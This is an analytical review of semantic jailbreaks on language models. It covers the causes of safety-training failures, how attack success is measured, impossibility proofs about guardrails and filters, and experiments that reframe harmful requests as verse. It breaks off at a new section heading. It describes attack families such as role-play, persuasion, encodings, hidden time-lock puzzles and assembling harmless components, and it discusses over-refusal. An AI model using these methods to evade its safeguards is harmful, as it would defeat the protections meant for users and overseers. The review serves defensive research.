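# Semantic attacks on language models and whether defences can anticipate them

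## What semantic attacks are and how models are trained against them

A semantic attack on a language model is a request in fluent, ordinary language that gets the model to give help it has learned to refuse. The attacker wants the same help but changes what the request appears to mean, for example by making it part of a story or giving a respectable reason for it. Semantic attacks are one kind of jailbreak, which is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and developers have trained their models against them for about as long. Whether that training can also work against attacks that nobody has written yet depends partly on how the training works and partly on what counts as a new attack.

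### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. It picks up chemistry, law and the conventions of crime fiction because these help with prediction, but nothing at this stage teaches it to refuse requests. A second stage trains it to follow instructions.

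*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the usual methods of safety training, which adjust an already trained model towards answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. This training makes refusals more likely in situations that resemble the training examples. It does not reliably remove what the model learned earlier, so a model that declines to explain something can often still explain it.

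Developers also put filters around the model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A guardrail is any rule, filter, classifier or training measure against harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, which limits the damage when one fails. When someone runs an open-weight model, one whose files are public, on their own machine, its safety training is usually the only safeguard. Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means having people attack the system with permission, and can then train the model against the weaknesses found.

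### Semantic and token-level jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak by starting with a plain request P that the model refuses. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack works if the answer is on topic for P. This definition separates the harm the attacker wants from the way of asking for it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call the harm the hazard and the way of asking the attack, and the same attack can be used for many hazards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for a wide range of hazards. In a semantic attack, the way of asking consists mostly of framing the request with a genre, role, setting or justification.

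*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by its target. A jailbreak works against the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, often through text the attacker has planted in a web page or an email.

Much early work on defences dealt with token-level attacks, which depend on unusual strings of characters. The best-known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), runs an automated search for a string that makes refusal less likely when it follows a harmful request. The string tends to look like gibberish, and that gives defenders something to measure. The usual gauge is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

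perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) ),

where P is the probability that a reference model assigns to each token. Predictable prose scores low. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000. The strings are also brittle. One defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority verdict; at a change rate of one character in ten, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time.

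Pratap and colleagues, who needed a definition for an audit of six defences, call a jailbreak semantic when it meets two conditions:

1. The prompt is fluent natural language, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text.
2. No compact part of the prompt exists whose removal would neutralise the attack, because the harmful content lies in the meaning of the whole.

Under the first condition, a filter for strange text has nothing to detect. Under the second, defences that delete or scramble part of the prompt also fail, because a story with a few misspelt words keeps its meaning.

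The definition describes an attack's text and leaves open how the attacker found it, so it fits some attacks poorly. Pratap and colleagues themselves list PAIR, a method in which one language model writes and rewrites attacks on another, among the token-level attacks. But PAIR's prompts are often readable prose, and those would meet both conditions. An encoded request fails the first condition, although people can write one without an optimiser.

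Semantic attacks come in a few broad kinds:

- fiction and role-play, in which the model speaks as a character or narrator;
- literary form, such as verse;
- persuasion, which offers the model reasons to comply;
- claimed authority, such as a professional position that would justify the request;
- a goal spread over several turns of conversation, so that no single message reveals it.

Attackers use the first kind most often. In a red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, 51% of the total.

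### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two causes for the failures of safety training, and later work still starts from them.

Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". A model learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing it would go against the first two. Role-play is an example, because staying in character is an instruction. They traced the conflict to the training objective. The objective used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes a penalty for drifting too far from the pre-trained model, so safety competes with behaviour learned in pre-training even while developers are training for safety. A larger model with the same objective would have the same conflict.

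The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow some requests that it has not been trained to refuse. This gap can widen as models become more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in a certain encoding, so attacks that relied on it failed. GPT-4 could follow them, but applied fewer safeguards than it did to requests in plain English. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity, because a filter cannot screen text that it cannot interpret.

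To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 jailbreak methods, most of them built from the two principles, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. The main set held 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, which the safety training should have covered. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. Yet for every request, at least one method worked on each model. In a control test, reversing the instructions that one attack relied on made the harmful answers disappear, which supports the proposed mechanism.

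Claude's results matter most for whether defences can anticipate attacks. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude even refused a harmless question posed within a role-play. Other kinds of attack still worked, so training against one family had not protected it against others. All these models are long out of date, so the finding shows how safety training failed in 2023, but not how often it fails now.

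Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has since added a general lack of robustness and a mixed group to the list. Researchers with access to models' internal activity have found that recognising harm and refusing are separable. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal without changing the model's internal judgement that the request was harmful. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks while the model was processing the prompt. A persona attack suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, an attack written by another model suppressed the harm signal, and an attack in the form of program code suppressed both. Better recognition of harm would presumably do little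 against the persona attack, since the model had already recognised the harm.

### Attack success rate, judges and over-refusal

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained harmful help. The judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded may be a human reader, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions.

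An attack's measured success rate can vary considerably with the choice of judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same answers. For 520 answers from Llama-3 under a token-level attack, one judge gave a success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while a human annotator gave 5.0%. Some of the spread came from errors, such as one judge flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest came from different ideas of harm, since some judges count any answer that does not refuse and others count only answers that could do damage. In one case the model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged and two others treated as parody. This problem is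 likely to be common with semantic attacks, because a model that agrees to write a story may write one that contains no usable help.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take the 392 from a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The new method's score used the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG's used a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2, fifty times each at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Many of the requests were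 mild, and an earlier study had found a 31% success rate on them at the first try, so the 83% reflects the test set as much as the model.

The rate of unsafe answers under attack should therefore be reported alongside the rate without an attack. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight systems the same 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the rate without an attack was already more than half the rate under attack. Results varied widely by hazard and type of attack. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Across all hazards, the rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct overrides and small perturbations. The benchmark has no figure for content framing and deception, a category closely relevant to semantic attacks, because of a limitation in the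 automated judge.

In a check against human labels, that judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It cannot have flagged safe answers at that rate across the whole benchmark, because it would then have reported at least 37.9% harm even for a perfectly safe system. Its false-positive rate on the full benchmark is unknown, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

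Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of the request it contained. Such a system would also refuse harmless requests from some novelists. This is over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program, and explains that stronger safety training can increase refusals of such questions as well as harmful ones. Over-refusal is no easier to measure than attack success. According to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), results depend heavily on the benchmark, the evaluator and the mix of prompts. But a low attack success rate means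 little without some measure of over-refusal, because a system that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Wordings, families and causes

The number of possible attacks depends on what counts as one attack. The smallest unit is the variant, one particular wording. In their work on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 strings of 50 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still too many fluent attacks to list. They collected 444,498 distinct attack texts from twenty public datasets. Many of these failed; in two competitions that contributed entries, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their aim.

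A family is a group of variants that work for the same reason, and the counts of families are small. Maple and colleagues use a scheme that sorts single-turn jailbreaks into four top-level families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven families. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes and present the completeness of their list as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. The numbers differ largely because researchers draw the lines between families in different places, so one may record a new family where another sees a variant of an old one. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) called it "quite impossible" to enumerate every technique.

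Attacks can also combine techniques, which further complicates the count. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a single technique a primitive and a combination a composite. Seventeen mechanisms, each either present or absent, would allow 131,071 combinations, though many would make no sense as prompts. In 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, combinations of simple attacks were among the strongest attacks.

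Causes are the largest unit, and the proposals so far number only a handful, beginning with the two from 2023.

Anticipating individual wordings is different from anticipating families of attacks. Defenders cannot prepare for every wording, but they do not need to if training on some members of a family protects against the rest. They can test this with new wordings from a known family. A harder test uses held-out attacks, which are of a kind that the defence's builders left out of its training data. Adaptive attacks, designed by people who know the defence and try to get around it, are a harder test still. Anticipating families depends on how complete the catalogue of known families is. Statisticians call the shortfall the missing mass, which here is the probability that the next successful attack belongs to a family nobody has recorded.

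Defenders who could remove the causes of attacks would not need a catalogue of them. But developers who diagnose mismatched generalisation learn only that their safety training has gaps, not where the gaps are. Competing objectives is a more specific diagnosis, and Wei and colleagues suggested a correspondingly drastic remedy for it, which was to build human values into the model from pre-training onwards instead of adding safety late.

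## Proofs that no fixed set of rules stops every prompt

The simplest argument against a complete defence is that there are too many possible prompts to test. Damianakis and Psounis assumed a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which gives 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of 100 tokens. That number is finite, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could even list the prompts.

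A rule can cover cases that nobody has listed, so a huge number of prompts does not by itself rule out a complete defence. For example, one can tell whether any of the 10^500 numbers of up to 500 digits is even by checking its last digit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives an example closer to guardrails, a filter for a fixed list of banned phrases, which reads a text once from beginning to end and gives the right verdict on texts of any length. What a model learns in safety training is less exact, but it also applies to prompts outside the training data. A proof that a complete defence is impossible therefore has to exclude every possible rule, and several researchers have attempted this.

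### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts a theorem of mathematical logic to guardrails. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version (Vassilev, 2026) in May 2026. In June, NIST announced it as a proof that some prompt will always get past any fixed set of guardrails.

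Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no finite, consistent set of mathematical rules is enough to prove every true mathematical statement. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version of the theorem based on the lengths of computer programs. A short program can print a million repetitions of one word, but a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. Chaitin showed that a given system of proof cannot prove that any particular string needs a program longer than some fixed limit, even though infinitely many strings do.

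To apply this to guardrails, Vassilev starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy, and Γ is the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev also uses the word for guardrails in general. The argument has five steps:

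1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest member, an attacker could add a harmless preface to that prompt and get a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true of infinitely many prompts.
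3. Imagine a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, shortest first. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
4. This search program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would print x, and T would be false of x. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds. T is true of infinitely many prompts, and the checker cannot verify it for any of them.

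Vassilev concludes that for any policy there are adversarial prompts that evade it and jailbreak the system. He extends the argument to real models, whose context window limits how much text they can take in at once. He also applies it to every type of AI system, present or future, because they all rely on computation.

### The gap between the theorem and its conclusion

The five steps largely follow Chaitin's proof, but they do not support the conclusion about jailbreaks. The statement that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of the shortest program that can print the prompt. A guardrail does not need to know this length to recognise a harmful request. Moreover, under Vassilev's definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in Γ.

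The theorem applies even to a system that refuses every prompt, because Γ then contains all prompts and is infinite. Once n is large, the checker cannot verify T for any prompt, yet no prompt jailbreaks the system. Vassilev later replaces Γ with the set of all prompts and uses the same proof to show that there are truths no AI system can verify. The proof needs no other change because it doesn't depend on the prompts being harmful.

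Letting Γ stand for the prompts that a policy ought to block, including those it misses, would not repair the argument. The search in step 3 would then need a procedure for recognising exactly those prompts, and a developer who had such a procedure could use it as the filter.

The version for finite context windows has an additional problem. The search program, which includes the checker and the procedure for recognising members of Γ, must be shorter than n bits. But a program can always print a text by quoting it in full, so T can be true of a prompt only if n is at most roughly the prompt's length in bits. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits. A guardrail model with a billion parameters, at eight bits each, takes up 8 billion bits. With a guardrail of that size, no value of n meets both conditions, and the argument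 produces no unverifiable statement.

Vassilev also makes an informal argument that is more relevant to semantic attacks. Guardrails have to interpret language, which is ambiguous. A fictional or professional setting makes the intent behind a request less certain, so a finite set of rules leaves attackers endless ways to hide a harmful purpose. This argument is plausible, but the proof doesn't use it. It is a claim about how well guardrails cope with ambiguity, which researchers can test by experiment.

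Direct published rebuttals of Vassilev's proof are hard to find. The closest to a criticism is the report by Amer and colleagues, which omits the proof from its survey of related work but reaches different conclusions about when a perfect filter can exist.

### Policies that no program can decide

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A guard is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both. They assume that the model can produce any finite string. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program can correctly determine whether any given string is forbidden. An exact guard would itself be such a program. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings, and every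 sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A program can always check whether a prompt contains a banned phrase, but many policies about meaning are undecidable, which means that no program can apply them correctly in every case. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made this point about computer code in *LLM Censorship*. They relied on Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. A filter that has to block code based on its behaviour, for example because it is malware, therefore cannot get every case right.

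This result concerns only the meaning of programs. It does not apply to most semantic attacks, because a short story or an appeal to professional need is not a program. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead their reader to do harm, but the extension requires an idealised reader who carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

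Undecidability also requires strings of unlimited length. Real models stop at a length limit, which makes the set of forbidden outputs finite, and every finite set is decidable. Amer and colleagues conclude that an exact guard always exists for such a model, although no general method produces it and it may need a great deal of computing resources. The same reasoning applies to prompts that fit in a context window, provided the policy fixes which prompts are forbidden. This is hard to reconcile with Vassilev's claim that his result covers real systems. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they add that detecting malware is still difficult in practice.

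### Changing the query and keeping the concept

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) models something much closer to semantic attacks. It splits each prompt into a concept (the information the user wants) and a query (the way of asking for it). The attacker can change the query, for example by putting the request into a story, but not the concept.

Their proof rests on three main assumptions:

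- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only how probable each answer is.
- After safety training, the model still gives answers that make sense for the request. Harmful answers have become less probable but have not disappeared.
- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by up to a distance ε.

Su and colleagues count a model as jailbroken when the total probability of harmful answers reaches some threshold p. At a threshold of 1%, the attacker would need about 100 tries on average to get one harmful answer. If the model has n possible answers for a harmful concept, the attacker can find a jailbreaking prompt with a probability of at least

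1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n−1))).

The probability is over the models that training might produce. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with the number of harmful answers among the n. γ measures how densely training concentrates models in the region that is safe even after the attacker's shift. More harmful answers or a stronger attacker raise the bound by bringing Φ closer to 1. Su and colleagues expect harmful answers to be numerous, because people can write the same harmful content in many ways and developers can supply only a limited number of safe replies.

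But the bound depends heavily on γ. If training placed every model in the region beyond the attacker's reach, γ would be so large that the bound would fall to zero or below, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues say that jailbreaks are unavoidable only if training has not concentrated models in an extremely safe area. Experiments would have to show whether it has. The theorem also assumes that a new query can shift the model by ε, so it is not evidence that framing can do this. And it covers only single prompts, whereas some semantic attacks take several turns.

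The theory did lead to a change in training. Su and colleagues blame a penalty, similar to the one that Wei and colleagues had criticised, for keeping harmful answers possible. It discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version, which developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers but which can still give harmful ones. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty to measure drift from the answers that the earlier version gave when a safety reminder preceded the request. Averaged over ten attacks and plain requests, the success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on one benchmark and from 28.40% to 20.89% on another. The success rate of persuasion, the most clearly semantic of the automated attacks, fell only from 28.75% to 27.00% on the first benchmark and stayed at 4% on the second.

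### Classifiers and filters weaker than the model

Developers often rely on a separate classifier to catch what safety training misses. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they describe as work in progress, argue that for some models no classifier can detect jailbreaks with arbitrarily high accuracy. They consider the most powerful model that can still be jailbroken, measuring power by accuracy and alignment together. If a perfect classifier existed for this model, a developer could attach it and return a safe message whenever it detected a jailbreak. The combined system would be more powerful than the most powerful model, which is a contradiction.

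The contradiction depends on what "most powerful" means. If the imagined model is the strongest of those that can be jailbroken, the combined system does not contradict this, because its perfect classifier stops jailbreaks from working. If the imagined model is the strongest of all possible models, the proof assumes from the start that even the best model can be jailbroken. The argument does not depend on the content of the prompts, so it is not specifically about meaning or concealment.

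Rao and colleagues also argue that a weaker model cannot detect every jailbreak of a stronger one, because an attacker can use language that only the stronger model understands. In a small demonstration, they translated three jailbreaks into Tamil and gave them to three models. The models then judged the nine responses. Llama 2, which understood little Tamil, judged none of them correctly. GPT-4o was right about all six responses from the two weaker models, but about only one of its own three. This attack works because the filter cannot read the prompt. A filter could refuse whatever it cannot read, although it would then also refuse legitimate requests from Tamil speakers. A filter can read a semantic attack in plain English, but it still has to judge what the request is for.

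*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous proof about weak filters. It uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which lock a message quickly but take a set amount of computing time to open. In the standard version, the key to the message is r^(2^t) mod N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone without the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and extra processors do not speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to compute the key quickly.

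In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and disguises the puzzle as ordinary text. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not, because Ball and colleagues assume that it runs much faster than the model. They also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, and they require it to accept innocent prompts with high probability. If time-lock puzzles are secure, no such filter can tell the disguised prompts from innocent ones.

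Ball and colleagues have to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them, which they concede is contrived. To defend the construction, they cite a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars. They also prove a result about output filters that holds even for filters with more computing time than the model, but there they define harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they do not rule out safety training or safeguards with access to the model's internals.

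Glukhov and colleagues give a separate proof, also about concealment, for outputs of limited length. They assume the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as a cipher, and the filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse. An encoded text is as harmful as the original to someone who can decode it, so the filter should block both. But any innocent text might be the encoded form of a harmful one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. This result is compatible with the exact guards of Amer and colleagues because they assume that the forbidden strings do not depend on what the reader can decode.

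Requiring the filter to block every text that might be a code is extreme. A user could decode a given weather report into dangerous instructions only with a table made for that purpose, and the table would in effect already contain the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would normally use general-purpose encodings, and that models make mistakes when they apply them.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that has more to do with meaning. A user asks for harmless components in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. A filter that examines one output at a time can stop this only by refusing the components to everyone. The user needs to know how the components fit together, though the model might supply that too. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users, instead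 of expecting a classifier to solve it.

### Usefulness as a premise

A model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken, so any valid proof that a complete defence is impossible must assume that the model is useful. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter accepts innocent prompts, and Su and colleagues exclude models that give every request the same reply. Vassilev makes no such assumption, so a model that refuses every request is a counterexample to his conclusion.

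Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, make the conflict with usefulness the subject of their theorem. They consider a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, and they prove that it cannot have all three of these properties:

- continuity, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites;
- preservation of usefulness, so that safe prompts stay as they are;
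- completeness, so that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

Suppose that each prompt has a harm score and that scores below a threshold τ are safe. Along a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the defence leaves every prompt unchanged until the score reaches τ. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave the first prompt that scores exactly τ unchanged. That prompt is not safe, so the defence is incomplete.

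The proof is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean. But it shows only that a prompt on the borderline of harm gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, they have to assume that, near the boundary, harm rises faster than the rewriting can reduce it. They also assume that prompts form a continuous space, although real prompts are separate strings of tokens. To account for this, they fit a continuous surface to the separate points.

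They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, without assuming continuity. In this version, a complete defence must rewrite two different prompts in the same way. This matters little if one of them is a request for something harmful, as when a defence replaces every harmful prompt with the same harmless one.

The theorem does not cover most defences against semantic attacks. A filter that refuses some prompts is not continuous, because it may block one of two very similar prompts and pass the other. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, output filters and classifiers that reject prompts. A developer who uses these still has to choose between missing some attacks and refusing some harmless requests, but the theorem does not quantify either.

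### Existence and the difficulty of finding a prompt

Even a sound proof that a successful prompt exists would not show how hard it is to find. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct one. Su and colleagues calculate the chance that a suitable query lies within the attacker's reach, but not how many queries the attacker would have to try. The proofs about concealment do include a method. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof can produce disguised prompts quickly, and the one in Glukhov and colleagues' needs only a suitable encoding. But these methods depend on a model that solves hidden puzzles or applies any cipher without error.

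Proving that a defence exists is also different from finding one. If the policy is fixed, a perfect filter for prompts of 100 tokens exists, since it could in principle be a list of 10^500 verdicts, but knowing this doesn't help a developer build one.

Amer and colleagues also prove that undecidability sets no minimum on the average error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings contains all but a tiny fraction δ of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one with probability below δ. A guard can therefore be wrong about infinitely many strings and still rarely make a mistake in ordinary use.

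A low average error rate does not protect against attackers, because they do not choose prompts at random. Suppose attackers account for a share α of all uses, each attempt succeeds with probability σ, and each success does damage of at least λ. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected damage per use is then at least α · σ · λ, however well the guard performs for everyone else. With invented figures, if one use in 10,000 is an attack and 5% of attacks succeed, a service with 100 million uses a day would have 500 successful attacks a day. None of the impossibility proofs gives a value for α, σ or λ, but red-team campaigns can measure how often attacks succeed and how much work they take.

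The proofs also provide little information about how serious the harm would be. Vassilev's argument covers any prompt that violates the operator's policy, whether the policy forbids weapons advice or rude jokes. Su and colleagues classify every answer as either harmful or safe, and acknowledge that the classification depends on culture, law and social norms.

NIST's practical advice depends more on how hard jailbreaks are to find than on whether they exist. NIST recommends constantly red-teaming to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuously updating guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev compares such attacks to zero-day exploits, which use software flaws that only the attacker knows about. In conventional software, these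 exploits have often required the resources of a state. He expects AI systems to be harder to protect because their input is ordinary language.

Rao and colleagues also recommend searching for attacks and patching them, and they consider an attack easy to prevent once it is known. Amer and colleagues suggest that a rule about meaning should specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it applies to. For AI agents that take actions, they prefer a monitor that observes every action and can stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, even though no program can predict from an agent's code what it will do. It does not help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

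In that case the defender has to rely on finding attacks and updating the guardrails. Updates make attacks harder only if the fix for one prompt also works on similar prompts. Otherwise, the attacker can reword the old prompt with far less effort than the developer put into the fix.

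## Experiments that keep the request and change its framing

If a model refuses a request because of what the user wants, it should refuse the same request however it is framed. Researchers test this by changing only the framing of a harmful request and comparing how often the model gives harmful help.

### What a fair comparison needs

An attack success rate needs a baseline, which in these experiments is usually the same request in plain prose. The two prompts must otherwise match. If the framed version is longer or asks for more detail, those differences, rather than the framing, may explain the result.

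The judge has to make the same errors on both sets of answers. Suppose it flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the judge reports a rate of

s · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose a judge labels as harmful a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. If s and f are the same for both framings, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), so a poor judge understates the effect but does not create one. But if f is 5% for answers to prose and 20% for answers to verse, the reported difference is 15 percentage points even when every answer is harmless.

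Errors of this size are realistic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. None of the attacks in that audit used a literary framing, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. Judges can also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), adding harmless framing around a harmful answer reversed the verdicts of language-model judges in 57% to 100% of cases.

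Finally, researchers should not select prompts by how well they worked. If someone tries 40 prompts on each of 26 models, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the best ten prompts will have an average success rate of about 62% by luck alone.

### Harmful requests in verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The team, from Icaro Lab and Sapienza University of Rome, wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, that expressed harmful requests through imagery. The requests concerned weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. The team sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

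The headline result of 62% has no control, because the team did not report how often the models answered the same 20 requests in prose. The team also labels the poems the "Top 20" in the results table, which suggests that it selected them from a larger set, although its description of the method mentions only 20.

A second experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. The team used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to convert 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, into verse. The original prose drew unsafe answers 8.08% of the time, and the verse drew them 43.07% of the time. Because the team converted the whole benchmark and discarded fewer than 1% of the results, selection can't explain the gap. The rate rose in all twelve hazard categories, including weapons, where it went from 6.81% to 45.13%.

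Bisconti and colleagues call the method universal in their title, meaning that it has some success against every family of models without being adjusted for each one. But the rate of unsafe answers rose by 23 to 62 percentage points for seven of the nine providers, compared with 7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. The abstract mentions success rates up to 18 times higher than for prose, but this matches a single model with a very low starting rate. Across all 25 models, the rate was about five times higher.

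Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the models tested, and one had written the verse. Human annotators checked 600 answers, about 1% of the total, and the team reports strong agreement with the judges. Under the instructions, any compliant engagement with a harmful request counted as unsafe, even if the answer contained little usable help.

A follow-up by mostly the same team raises doubts about whether verse itself is the cause. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bulk conversion with one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, and found a similar gap between prose (10.4%) and verse (46.9%). But the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. The published conversion instructions also called for more than a change of form, so some poems may have been more pointed requests for harmful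 help than the originals.

The team also hand-labelled the answers to a smaller set of 20 matched pairs, which covered the same four areas as the hand-written poems of 2025. The model gave seven unsafe answers to the verse and six to the prose. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, but the 30% rate for prose suggests that a good part of the earlier 62% could have come from the requests themselves.

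To find out which features of a poem matter, Sorokoletova and colleagues took 30 pairs of poems and prose versions, removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose. Removing the rhyme scheme turned five unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers traced all seven changes to vocabulary, because making the lines rhyme had meant replacing some explicit words. When they swapped the explicit words between the versions, the answers changed consistently.

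The bulk experiments are therefore good evidence that most of the models gave more harmful help in response to these rewritten prompts. The evidence that poetic form was responsible is much weaker, because the models may have been refusing certain words that poems tend to avoid.

### Requests inside a story

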